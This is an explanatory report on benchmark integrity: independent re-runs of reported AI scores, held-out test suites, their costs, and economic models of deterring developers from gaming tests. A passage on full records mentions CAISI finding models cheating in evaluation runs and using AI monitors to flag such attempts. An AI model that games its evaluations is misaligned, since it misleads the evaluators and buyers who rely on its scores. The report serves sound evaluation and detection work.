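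A plan that a developer registers for a test it runs itself proves little, because the developer has had access to its model from the start and may already have run the test and liked the result. Registration proves much more when someone else runs the test, on tasks the developer has never had.

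## Independent re-runs of reported scores

Repeating a test on the same tasks checks whether a developer's reported score is accurate and how much it depended on the test conditions, but not whether the model would do as well on new tasks. Outside evaluators have measured scores 15 and 21 points below a developer's, but a different harness or computing budget can cause a difference that large even if the developer never optimized for the test.

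A re-run will reproduce the score of a model that has memorised the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, should score about 59% on GPQA-Main whoever runs the test, but would probably score only about 50% on fresh questions.

### Lessons from repeated studies in psychology

SCORE, a DARPA-funded research programme, applied both kinds of check to papers from the social and behavioural sciences, as well as a third in which researchers analysed the original data in their own way. The results below come from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

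| Check | Closest equivalent in AI | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | Re-run in the developer's harness | 143 | 54% reproduced precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Same data, other reasonable analyses | Re-run in another harness | 100 | 34% of reanalyses came very close to the original result, and 74% reached the same conclusion |
| New data | Test on a held-out suite | 164 | 49% replicated |

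SCORE's researchers found that these measures were only weakly related, so a paper that passed one check could easily fail another. They couldn't check most papers, because data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600. When the original researchers had shared both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely, compared with 11% when SCORE's researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing may not explain the whole difference, because careful researchers may be more willing to share.

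The success rate also depended on the definition of success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports rates from 29% to 75% for the new-data replications across 13 criteria. Anyone planning a re-run should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure.

When a single replication fails, the second laboratory may have made a mistake or tested unusual people. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) addressed this by having many laboratories follow the same protocols, which experts had reviewed in advance. They tested each of 28 published findings on about half of 125 groups of participants. Fifteen of the effects appeared again, and the median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

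The results varied little from one group to another. Eleven effects showed statistically significant variation, but only one varied even moderately. Effects that were close to zero overall were mostly close to zero everywhere, so a few badly run laboratories couldn't explain the failures. Without shared protocols, Klein and colleagues could not have separated differences between people from differences in method.

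Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues argue in *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (2025) that replication on this scale is most worthwhile when a wrong result could do serious harm, as in vaccine trials. They add that teams can design similar studies separately and pool the results without a central funder.

### Why Epoch's FrontierMath scores were lower than OpenAI's

When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when allowed to run Python code. OpenAI (2025) called the figure provisional. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, got 11% with its own harness, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

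OpenAI's larger o3 model had a similar discrepancy. OpenAI announced a score of over 25% in December 2024, when no model on the market had reached 2%. Epoch tested the public version after its April 2025 release and got about 10%, as BusinessGhana reported.

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The two o3-mini scores differed by 21 points, and the standard error of that difference would be less than 5 points even if each score came from only 150 problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. In o3's case, OpenAI had also tested a different version of the model.

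A difference in harness alone could explain a gap between a reported score and an independent re-run. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 39% for o3-mini with an open-source harness and 61% with its own internal tools. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on the same benchmark moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Computing power probably contributed too. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used far more computation on each problem than usual. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had the records of the high-scoring o3-mini run. He described extremely long reasoning in which the model caught many of its own mistakes, and he was fairly sure nobody could get the same performance from the public version.

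OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had announced in December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had since optimised the model for cost and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, found that the public version did significantly worse than the December one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

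The selection of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap between o3-mini's scores of 11% and 32%. If OpenAI tested the model on part of Epoch's set, selection alone would produce that gap only if problems the model could solve were about three times as common in that part as in the whole set. OpenAI also reported over 28% on the hardest tier, which doesn't suggest an easy selection.

Training on the benchmark problems is a poor explanation for the discrepancy between OpenAI's score and Epoch's, though some people suspected OpenAI of it because the company owned the problems it had commissioned. If Epoch tested the same model on largely the same problems, such training would have raised its score too, so a matching score would not have ruled it out. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Glazer's personal opinion that OpenAI had not trained on the problems and his warning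 that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it finished its own evaluation. Epoch's evaluation could check the reported score, but testing whether training had inflated it would require problems OpenAI had never seen.

The re-run showed that the headline scores came from configurations that customers couldn't use. OpenAI's December results for o3 had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

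Other re-runs have produced scores close to those the developers reported. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with published scores for eight leading models, each from a different developer. The published scores averaged 0.7 points higher, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPQA Diamond is a simple multiple-choice test, so the harness affects scores less than it does on programming tasks.

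Epoch's comparison would reliably detect inflation in any one score only if it reached roughly 6 to 9 points. Its standard errors seem to include variation from the choice of test questions, although the reported scores and the re-runs used the same questions. A comparison based only on run-to-run noise would detect smaller differences.

### Separating the causes with a factorial re-run

OpenAI's and Epoch's tests of o3-mini differed in several ways at once, whereas a factorial design changes each condition separately. The simplest version has evaluators run one model in both harnesses on both sets of tasks. The example below assumes that the two organisations used different problems, and the 24% and 17% figures are invented.

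| | OpenAI's problems | Epoch's problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's harness | 32% | 24% |
| Epoch's harness | 17% | 11% |

Switching only the harness, from OpenAI's to Epoch's, lowers the model's score by 15 points on OpenAI's problems and 13 on Epoch's, an average of 14. Switching only the problems lowers it by 8 points in OpenAI's harness and 6 in Epoch's, an average of 7. The two averages add up to the full 21-point difference. If the harness were the only cause, the model would score 32% on both problem sets in OpenAI's harness and 11% on both in Epoch's.

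The 7-point gap could have arisen because OpenAI's problems were easier or because OpenAI had optimized for them. To find out, evaluators would run reference models through the same four tests and calculate an adjusted gap. They would also need one of the two sets to be held out from OpenAI.

This design can also detect when a developer has tuned the harness itself to the public tasks, since such a harness would help more on those tasks than on new ones. In the example, OpenAI's harness helps about equally on both sets.

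Testing two problem sets, two harnesses, two computing budgets and two versions of the model would make sixteen combinations. Evaluators could estimate the average effect of each condition from a well-chosen eight if no three conditions interact. They would still need enough problems to detect those effects. With 250 problems in one set, 50 in the other and scores near 20%, the smallest detectable difference between the sets is about 17 points, so evaluators would usually miss a 7-point effect. The effect of the harness is easier to measure because evaluators run both harnesses on the same problems.

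Epoch couldn't have run the full design in 2025, because it didn't know all of OpenAI's methods and the high-scoring configurations weren't public. But changing even one condition can be informative. In September 2026, OpenAI published a near-perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the foundation got 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Someone who saw only the standard result might have suspected OpenAI of inflating the score by 37 points.

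Forlini also found that OpenAI had changed several scores in its announcement within about a day. For example, OpenAI listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, then 78%, then 83%. OpenAI said it was fixing the numbers to reflect its best estimates. Evaluators should save a dated copy of any score they plan to check.

The computing resources available during a test can affect a model's score. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource limits and kept everything else the same (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*). The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the model could solve some tasks with memory-intensive methods. Anthropic recommends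 scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test setups are documented and matched.

### Joint tests by government safety institutes

Small choices can change a score even when the testers have nothing to gain from it. In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each ran GSM8K on the open model Llama-3.1 405B. All three gave the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their initial scores still differed by more than 5 points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

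The Singapore, US and UK teams shared their code and records and traced the difference in their scores to how the software extracted answers and how much text the model could write. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. This 6.3-point change is larger than the 4.5-point gap that a comparison of GSM8K and GSM1k can reliably detect, so using Singapore's original settings for only one of those suites could have led to a false accusation of targeted optimization.

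On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US institute spent extra time improving its prompt and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 with the US prompt, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with the UK's. All three prompts were valid, so there was no single correct score. Singapore AISI reports that the range of scores across prompts described the model's abilities more fully.

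UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later test of AI agents, in which teams from several countries ran two open models on two cybersecurity benchmarks, starting from shared settings and then varying them. Raising the temperature lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt led to almost no extra successes. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. The teams caution that they tested few models and variations and had limited statistical power.

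In Many Labs 2, by contrast, where a study took place had little effect on its results. The psychologists had agreed on their protocols before they started, whereas the safety institutes found out while testing on GSM8K which settings they needed to agree on. Singapore AISI says the exercise led the institutes to discuss preregistration for future tests.

A shared protocol won't make scores comparable unless evaluators also use the same working copy of the model. Epoch AI tested open models through different hosting companies and found that some returned errors or cut answers short. These problems were worse for a newer model than an established one, so independent scores may be least reliable just after a release, when people most want them. The developer's own service can provide a reference score, but evaluators with a held-out suite would have to send their tasks to the developer.

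### What full records can reveal

Evaluators can learn more than a score from a re-run if they keep a full record of every attempt. The cheating that Hamin and Edelman found in CAISI's records may have raised models' average scores by about 0.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and about 5 points on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity suite. Anyone who repeated the CVE-Bench test with the same flawed grading could have got the same inflated score and taken it as confirmation.

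People can't read thousands of long records, so CAISI had several AI models flag suspicious attempts and used human checks to refine the models' instructions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the models were more reliable when they also had the intended solution to each task.

Records can also show why two evaluators got different scores. CAISI read records that others had published and discovered that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they were not. It now runs coding tests offline. CAISI suggests protecting a held-out suite by publishing records for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest secret.

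### The information and access evaluators need

Most published results lack the information needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting was missing, usually the token limit or the temperature. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none. Some of the missing settings may be published in places the collection doesn't cover.

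Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than 5%. In a broader count in the same paper, covering every pair that more than one party had reported, only 7.2% differed by that much. Neither count adjusts for random error, so some differences are probably due to chance.

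For an open model, good documentation may be enough for a re-run. For a closed one, evaluators also need the exact version that the developer tested, the developer's harness, the same computing budget, and the full records, including the model's reasoning. An enclave like the one in the double-blind pilot could let them use a secret harness without seeing its code.

The nonprofit evaluator METR got much of this access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version of the model, its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's programming harness (METR, 2026). But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Under such terms, readers can't know whether OpenAI would have allowed METR to publish an unfavourable result.

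METR also studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets an evaluator protect company secrets while telling readers how far to trust the published version.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced new arrangements with evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope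 and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Redactions and delays could make a re-run much less useful. If a developer kept its harness and computing budget confidential, readers might learn that an evaluator got a lower score without learning why. A delay of a few weeks could mean that customers choose a model before they see the result. A contract could prevent this by guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish the score, model version and token limit, and by setting a maximum delay before the test begins.

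## What the practices cost and whether they deter

At plausible rates of pay, a held-out suite of short questions that reliably detects a 3-point gap costs about $300,000. A suite of day-long agent tasks costs about 20 times as much and reliably detects only gaps of 10 points or more. Whether either suite deters gaming depends on how often evaluators test, how often they catch a distortion and how much the developer then loses. Nobody seems to have measured whether held-out suites change AI developers' behaviour, and the best evidence from schools is about detection rather than deterrence.

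### A budget for two suites

Evaluators have published the cost of running AI tests, but the cost of writing the tasks is much harder to find. The figures below for writing, checking, security and replacement are therefore assumptions.

The first suite has 2,800 school-level questions. If a model solves about 80% of them, evaluators can detect a 3-point gap against a public suite of the same size. Scale AI kept 57% of its drafts for GSM1k, and at that rate the evaluators would need about 4,900 drafts. The second suite has 400 programming or research tasks, each of which would take a skilled person about a day. If the model solves half of them, the smallest detectable gap is 10 points. At the same rate, the evaluators would need 700 drafts, but the number may be higher because long tasks have more ways to go wrong.

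In both cases, the evaluators test one suspect model and five reference models, once on every task in the public and held-out suites.

| Item | 2,800 short questions | 400 day-long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (assumed) | $98,000 (4,900 drafts at $20) | $1.68 million (700 drafts at $2,400) |
| Checking (assumed) | $73,500 ($15 a draft) | $840,000 ($1,200 a draft) |
| Running (published prices, assumed length) | $7,700 (33,600 answers at 23 cents) | $2.28 million (4,800 attempts at $475) |
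| Security (assumed) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Replacing half the tasks (assumed) | $86,000 | $1.26 million |
| Total | $315,000 | $6.1 million |

The writing costs are based on an assumed half hour per question at $40 an hour, and three days per agent task at $100 an hour. Checking includes having a second person solve each draft.

The 23 cents covers a 300-token question and a 3,000-token answer from Claude Opus 4.1. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists that model's September 2025 prices as $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. On the much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash, all 33,600 answers would cost about $40.

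The $475 is the cost per paper of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one complete run at about $9,500, including grading. PaperBench is probably the closest published match for day-long tasks, but other agent benchmarks are far cheaper. MLE-Bench, whose 75 data-science competitions run for 24 hours each, costs about $5,500, or $73 per competition. At that price, running the six models would cost $350,000 instead of $2.28 million.

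Shorter agent tasks cost even less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected prices for seven benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents. A task from SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $3.26, but configurations ranged from 8 cents to $32. A single run of GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, cost a median of $140 and at most $2,829.

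The choice of harness can affect the cost of an evaluation as much as the choice of model. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of harness and model cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. An evaluator who registers an expensive harness has to pay for it six times.

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Hugging Face calculates that repeating the whole evaluation eight times, to measure how reliable the agents are, would raise the cost to $320,000. Neither figure includes staff time. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before HAL's shared software reduced this to hours. Kapoor and colleagues also had to discard one harness's results on a customer-service benchmark after its records showed that test data had leaked, so evaluators should budget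 for repeat runs.

### Why power costs most on agent tasks

Detecting a 3-point gap with agent tasks would take about 4,400 tasks in each suite and, on the same assumptions, cost about $66 million, mostly for writing and running them. If the reference models' results had a correlation of 0.5 with the suspect's, using them would reduce the smallest detectable gap by only about a fifth under both budgets.

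Spending more on held-out tasks also can't make up for a small public suite. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so for a model that solves half of them in single attempts, the smallest detectable gap between public and held-out scores is about 15 points, however many held-out tasks the evaluators buy. Repeated attempts and reference models would lower that limit, but each requires more runs.

Evaluators have found ways to shorten tests, but these mostly preserve rankings rather than scores. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks but barely changed the agents' ranking. The shorter tests predicted scores much less accurately than rankings, especially for an unfamiliar harness. This matters for replication suites because the gap they measure is a difference between scores. Choosing tasks by their past pass rates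 could also create a false gap if those rates came from only a few agents, as noisy selection did for ImageNetV2.

Hugging Face considers sharing evaluation records the cheapest way to cut costs. A developer, a university group and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, although one complete set of records would serve all three. Records from a held-out suite, however, contain the secret tasks, so the evaluator can share them only with people allowed to see the suite.

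High costs can also make evaluators dependent on the companies they test. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before partnering with OpenAI, which came to own the problems it paid for.

### Costs other than money

When tasks are secret, outsiders can't check them for faults or study which kinds of question a model gets wrong. This makes a low score less useful to everyone, including the developer. Truong and colleagues add that a growing number of private benchmarks could leave buyers with conflicting rankings and no way to find out why they differ.

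Held-out results also come later. A developer can publish its score on a public benchmark the day it releases a model, while an evaluator still has to register a plan, agree on terms and run the test. Building the suite can take much longer. GSM1k appeared three years after GSM8K, and by then many developers had used GSM8K scores to promote their models.

Small developers may find it harder to take part, because a legal agreement and an enclave cost about the same for a company of any size, and evaluators with limited money will tend to test famous models. If buyers come to expect a held-out score, a small company without one may look less trustworthy even if it has done nothing wrong. Free government testing would help, but NIST's programme will accept very few outside models in its first phase.

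### When gaming pays

A developer who cares only about profit will game a public suite if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. The expected loss is

chance of being tested × chance of a flag × loss if flagged

Suppose gaming an evaluation is worth $10 million to a developer, being flagged would cost it $50 million, and evaluators test half of all developers. If the test catches 30% of developers who game the evaluation, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × $50 million = $7.5 million, so gaming pays. If it catches 60% of them, the expected loss is $15 million, so gaming doesn't pay. The test has to catch at least 40% of them to deter gaming.

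False accusations raise that requirement, because an honest developer still risks being flagged. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the honest developer's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × 50 = 1.25. The incentive to be honest is the expected loss from gaming minus this amount, so the test now has to catch 45% of gamers.

Evaluators could increase the penalty instead. With a penalty of 100 per flag, even a test that caught 30% of gamers would deter gaming, but the expected loss to each honest developer would double to 2.5. Tightening the threshold to correct for testing 30 developers nearly eliminates false flags, but it lowers the power to detect a 4.5-point gap between GSM8K and GSM1k from 80% to 37%. The expected loss from gaming is then 9.2, which is too small to deter it. Evaluators could also use a second fresh suite to retest everyone who fails the first. If the two tests were independent, this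 would catch 64% of gamers and wrongly flag one honest developer in 400, compared with 37% and one in 600 under the stricter threshold, but the evaluators would have to pay for another suite.

The calculation so far treats gaming as all or nothing, but a developer can also game a little. The next table assumes that each point of inflation is worth 2 and that evaluators compare suites the size of GSM8K and GSM1k. The last column is the expected loss from gaming minus the expected loss an honest developer faces.

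| Inflation | Gain | Chance of a flag | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 2 points | 4 | 24% | 4.7 |
| 5 points | 10 | 88% | 21 |

The test strongly deters a 5-point distortion but makes a 1-point distortion worthwhile. A developer may want no more than that on a leaderboard where one point separates the top two models.

*Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a group of English-French language models, includes a similar calculation for several competing developers. Each one chooses a level of contamination *c* between 0 and 1. Its payoff is

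*m*(*c* − *c̄*) − γ − α*c* − β*p*(*c*)

Here *c̄* is the average contamination of its competitors, and *m* is the value of a lead over them. γ is a fixed cost of contaminating at all, α is the damage to the model's other abilities, β is the penalty, and *p*(*c*) is the chance of detection.

A developer can't change *c̄*, so its best choice is the same whatever the others do. If all developers contaminate equally, none gains a lead and all bear the costs, so as a group they would be better off with a rule that stopped them all. The fixed cost can also deter the small distortions that a held-out suite tends to miss.

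Nobody knows the values of these quantities. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that models with a higher leaderboard rank tend to have more commercial users. That doesn't show how much a developer gains from a gamed point, because better models would attract more users even if leaderboards didn't exist. The gain probably also varies a great deal, because a point or two could move a developer from second place to first but would do little for one in twentieth place.

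### Keeping developers uncertain

Truong and colleagues base their case for secret tasks partly on an economic model whose assumptions matter for AI testing. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) consider an employer who needs work on two tasks. Each worker finds one of the tasks easier, and only the worker knows which. If the employer pays the same rate for both, each worker does only the task they find easier.

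An employer who knew which task each worker found harder could solve this by paying more for that task. Otherwise, workers who find the better-paid task easy will choose the same contract and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of openly stated, fixed pay rates can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

The employer can instead announce that a coin toss, held after the work is done, will decide which task pays more. Workers who dislike risk will then do some of each task, so that they earn a reasonable amount however the coin lands. But they will want higher pay in return for the risk.

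Open rules do better than secrecy if the employer knows as much as the worker, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done. Secrecy does best when workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and the employer can measure their performance accurately. Ederer and colleagues also assume that pay rises in proportion to measured performance. A sufficiently complicated open contract could do better than the coin toss, but workers might not understand it.

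AI developers do know more than evaluators about which scores they can raise easily, as these assumptions require, but it is less clear that they dislike risk. If most of the publicity goes to whichever model comes first, a developer may prefer to put all its effort into one subject and hope the test emphasises it.

A matched held-out suite also hides much less than the employer's coin toss. The developer knows the questions will be, say, grade-school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, even without seeing them. The theory better supports tests that vary the subject or format unpredictably, but those are harder to compare with a public suite.

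*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a judge who accepts or rejects candidates based on a score that the candidates can inflate at a cost. In its main example, adapted here to AI, an evaluator wants to certify every model whose true score is at least 50, and each point of inflation costs a developer a third of what the certificate is worth.

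If the pass mark is 50, developers whose models have true scores of 48 and 49 will inflate those scores and pass. The evaluator can stop this by raising the pass mark to 52. A developer at 49 would then have to spend as much as the certificate is worth to get it, and so would gain nothing. But developers at 50 and 51, who deserve to pass, now have to inflate their scores too. If there is one model at each score, these two developers together waste as much as one certificate is worth.

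A lottery can avoid the waste. The evaluator certifies a model that scores 49 a third of the time, one that scores 50 two-thirds of the time, and one that scores 51 or more every time. Each extra point then adds at most a third to the probability of getting a certificate. That gain is worth no more than it costs to inflate the score by a point, so nobody has a reason to do it. The drawback is that the evaluator will sometimes certify a model that scores 49 and sometimes reject one that scores 50.

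This works only if the evaluator keeps to the lottery. Once developers stop inflating their scores, the evaluator would make fewer mistakes by certifying every model that scores 50 or above and no others. Developers who expect that change will start inflating again. Giving two identical models different results may also be unfair or illegal. Braverman and Garg suggest noisier measurements as a more practical alternative, since an evaluator who sees only a noisy score can't go back to a precise rule.

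Using fresh tasks for each test adds noise to the scores, so inflating a score near the pass mark by one point is no longer certain to change the result. But the noise also makes gaps between public and held-out scores harder to detect. An evaluator who wants to catch gaming may therefore prefer a different suite size from one who wants to deter it.

Braverman and Garg assume that inflating a score never improves the candidate. This is reasonable for memorised answers but not for every kind of training. They also doubt that secrecy works for long, because information about the rules tends to leak.

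### Private benchmarks and saturation

If secrecy prevented developers from fitting models to a test, private benchmarks might stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, checked this for 60 benchmarks, 56 of them public and four private. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Their measure takes the difference between the first and fifth best scores and divides it by that difference's standard error:

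saturation = exp(−(difference / standard error)²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five scores are almost equal, and close to 0 when they are far apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone.

Four private benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion. Four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would have a 6% chance of including no highly saturated ones. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been highly saturated, a simple count would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The continuous measure may be somewhat more sensitive, but not enough to rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

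Saturation is also different from gaming. The best models may reach similar scores because they can all do the tasks, in which case a secret benchmark will saturate as quickly as a public one. Gaming can make a benchmark look less saturated if one developer inflates its score above the others.

The study's clearest patterns were that benchmarks with more test items were less saturated and older benchmarks were more saturated. About 55% of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, though this difference alone was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues think that years of optimization against a fixed test bring the top scores together, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

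GSM1k can't show whether held-out suites deter targeted optimization either. Most of the models it tested came from developers who had no reason to expect a held-out replication of GSM8K. The small gaps between the leading companies' GSM8K and GSM1k scores may show that their GSM8K scores were accurate, but fear of GSM1k can't have been the reason.

### Hidden questions in school tests

Schools have faced this problem for much longer. Many American states judge schools and teachers by pupils' test scores, and the scores often rise more than the pupils' knowledge does. Researchers call this score inflation and usually measure it by comparing gains on the state's test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that has few consequences for schools and that teachers rarely prepare pupils for.

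In studies cited in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016), scores on state tests rose two to six times as much as scores on NAEP. In one state, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, while NAEP scores did not improve. In New York, the gain in eighth-grade maths on the state test was nearly seven times the gain on NAEP.

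A separate audit test has drawbacks that also apply to held-out suites. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, point out that such a test may cover different material from the main test, use a different scale or be available only for certain years. Pupils may also make less effort when they know that a test doesn't count. An AI model probably won't make less effort for this reason, but its developer may run it with less care or a smaller computing budget when the developer expects no benefit from the score.

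They proposed putting audit questions into the real test instead. For example, questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, because pupils can't work out square roots by hand. One test-preparation book therefore advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. An audit question would allow calculators and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Pupils would need to understand the theorem to solve it, because the memorised ratios wouldn't help.

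Koretz and Béguin expected such questions to make narrow test preparation less attractive and easier to detect. This was an argument for the design, not a finding.

Koretz and colleagues later tried the idea in New York, where officials already accepted that scores were inflated. In one study, they added audit questions to a trial test that had no consequences for pupils. In another, they placed up to four in each version of the state's real maths test. In a third, they used questions the state itself had added on topics it had not tested before.

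Because the audit questions might have been harder than the ordinary ones, the researchers checked whether the difference in scores was larger for pupils whose teachers had the strongest reason to coach them, such as pupils who had scored just below the pass mark the year before. Reference models serve a similar purpose in AI testing.

In many of the trials, the difference was larger for these pupils or for pupils in poorer schools, as the researchers had predicted. Some other trials found nothing. The studies had low statistical power, partly because each pupil answered so few audit questions, so these null results don't show that the method doesn't work. But Koretz and colleagues tested only whether audit questions could detect inflation, not whether teachers taught differently afterwards.

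After the comparison with NAEP, New York's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents publicly called the state's results misleading and promised less predictable tests. The state then made its tests longer and added topics it had left out. So the audit led to a better test, which may have discouraged coaching, but the studies don't show that it did.

The evidence of changed behaviour is clearer for a cruder kind of inflation. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, teachers in New York raised pupils' exam scores to reach the pass mark. Pupils were five times as likely to score 65, the lowest pass, as 64 on the English exam, and 14 times as likely on the history exam. Later research confirmed that reforms the research team had proposed in 2011 were very successful. This suggests that people will stop inflating scores when the rules make it difficult. But altering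 a score is easier to identify and forbid than narrow teaching, and it is more like a developer misreporting its own results than one training on a test.

### Voluntary tests and missing penalties

Deterrence fails if developers who game evaluations can choose not to take the test. NIST's programme is voluntary, and confidential computing requires the developer's cooperation. In the earlier example, evaluators tested half of all developers. If every developer who games evaluations declines, their chance of being tested is zero, and even a perfect test with a huge penalty will not deter them.

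Buyers could counter this by treating a refusal as a warning sign. Honest developers would then have a reason to volunteer, which would make the remaining refusals look more suspicious. But this works only if taking part is cheap and open to everyone. As long as NIST accepts very few models, a missing score may just mean that the developer didn't get a place.

Evaluators can test open-weight models without permission, and they can test closed models as ordinary customers. Testing a closed model this way exposes the tasks, so the evaluator may have to use up part of the suite each time to make the threat of testing believable.

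Penalties are also weak. Scale AI could publish the gaps it found with GSM1k but had no authority to punish anyone. OpenAI's promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems was only verbal, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) also reports. If OpenAI broke that promise, it would be hard for Epoch to prove what the terms were or claim compensation.

The developer's main risk is therefore to its reputation, and this risk is smaller the later a flag appears. If a company attracts most of its customers in the weeks after a release, a flag six months later comes after it has made those sales and perhaps replaced the model. Large buyers could increase the loss by writing held-out results into their contracts, with a refund if the adjusted gap exceeds an agreed size. That size would need to be large enough that honest developers rarely owed refunds because of chance.

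### Training on the whole task type

A developer worried about being caught by a held-out suite can train on new questions of the same type instead of giving up targeted optimization. This raises its scores on both the public benchmark and the held-out suite, leaving no gap between them to flag.

This may be what evaluators wanted. If a model learns to solve fresh grade-school maths problems as well as the public ones, it really has become better at grade-school maths. The held-out suite would have pushed the developer towards more useful training by making memorisation risky. The workers in Ederer and colleagues' study respond to secrecy similarly, by doing some of the work they would otherwise have avoided.

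Research on schools helps separate the useful cases from the others. Koretz and Béguin distinguish coaching, such as memorising the Pythagorean ratios, from reallocation, in which teachers move time from untested topics to tested ones. Coaching makes pupils look better at a topic than they are. Reallocation does improve pupils' knowledge of the tested topics, but their overall score exaggerates what they know about the subject.

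Training on the whole task type can either coach a model for the test or improve the skill being tested. A model that learns how grading scripts for programming tasks usually behave has received coaching. A model that practises repairing Python code gets better at it, and a customer who needs that skill can trust its score. But a customer who takes the score as a measure of general programming ability may be disappointed, because the developer may have neglected other languages and the design of new software.

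Evaluators could find either problem by adding a small set of audit tasks to the matched suite, as Koretz and Béguin proposed for schools. Some would change features that shouldn't matter, such as question format, and others would cover parts of the subject that the public suite omits. If a model did well on the matched tasks but badly on the audit tasks, and reference models didn't show the same drop, the model would have learned the test better than the subject.
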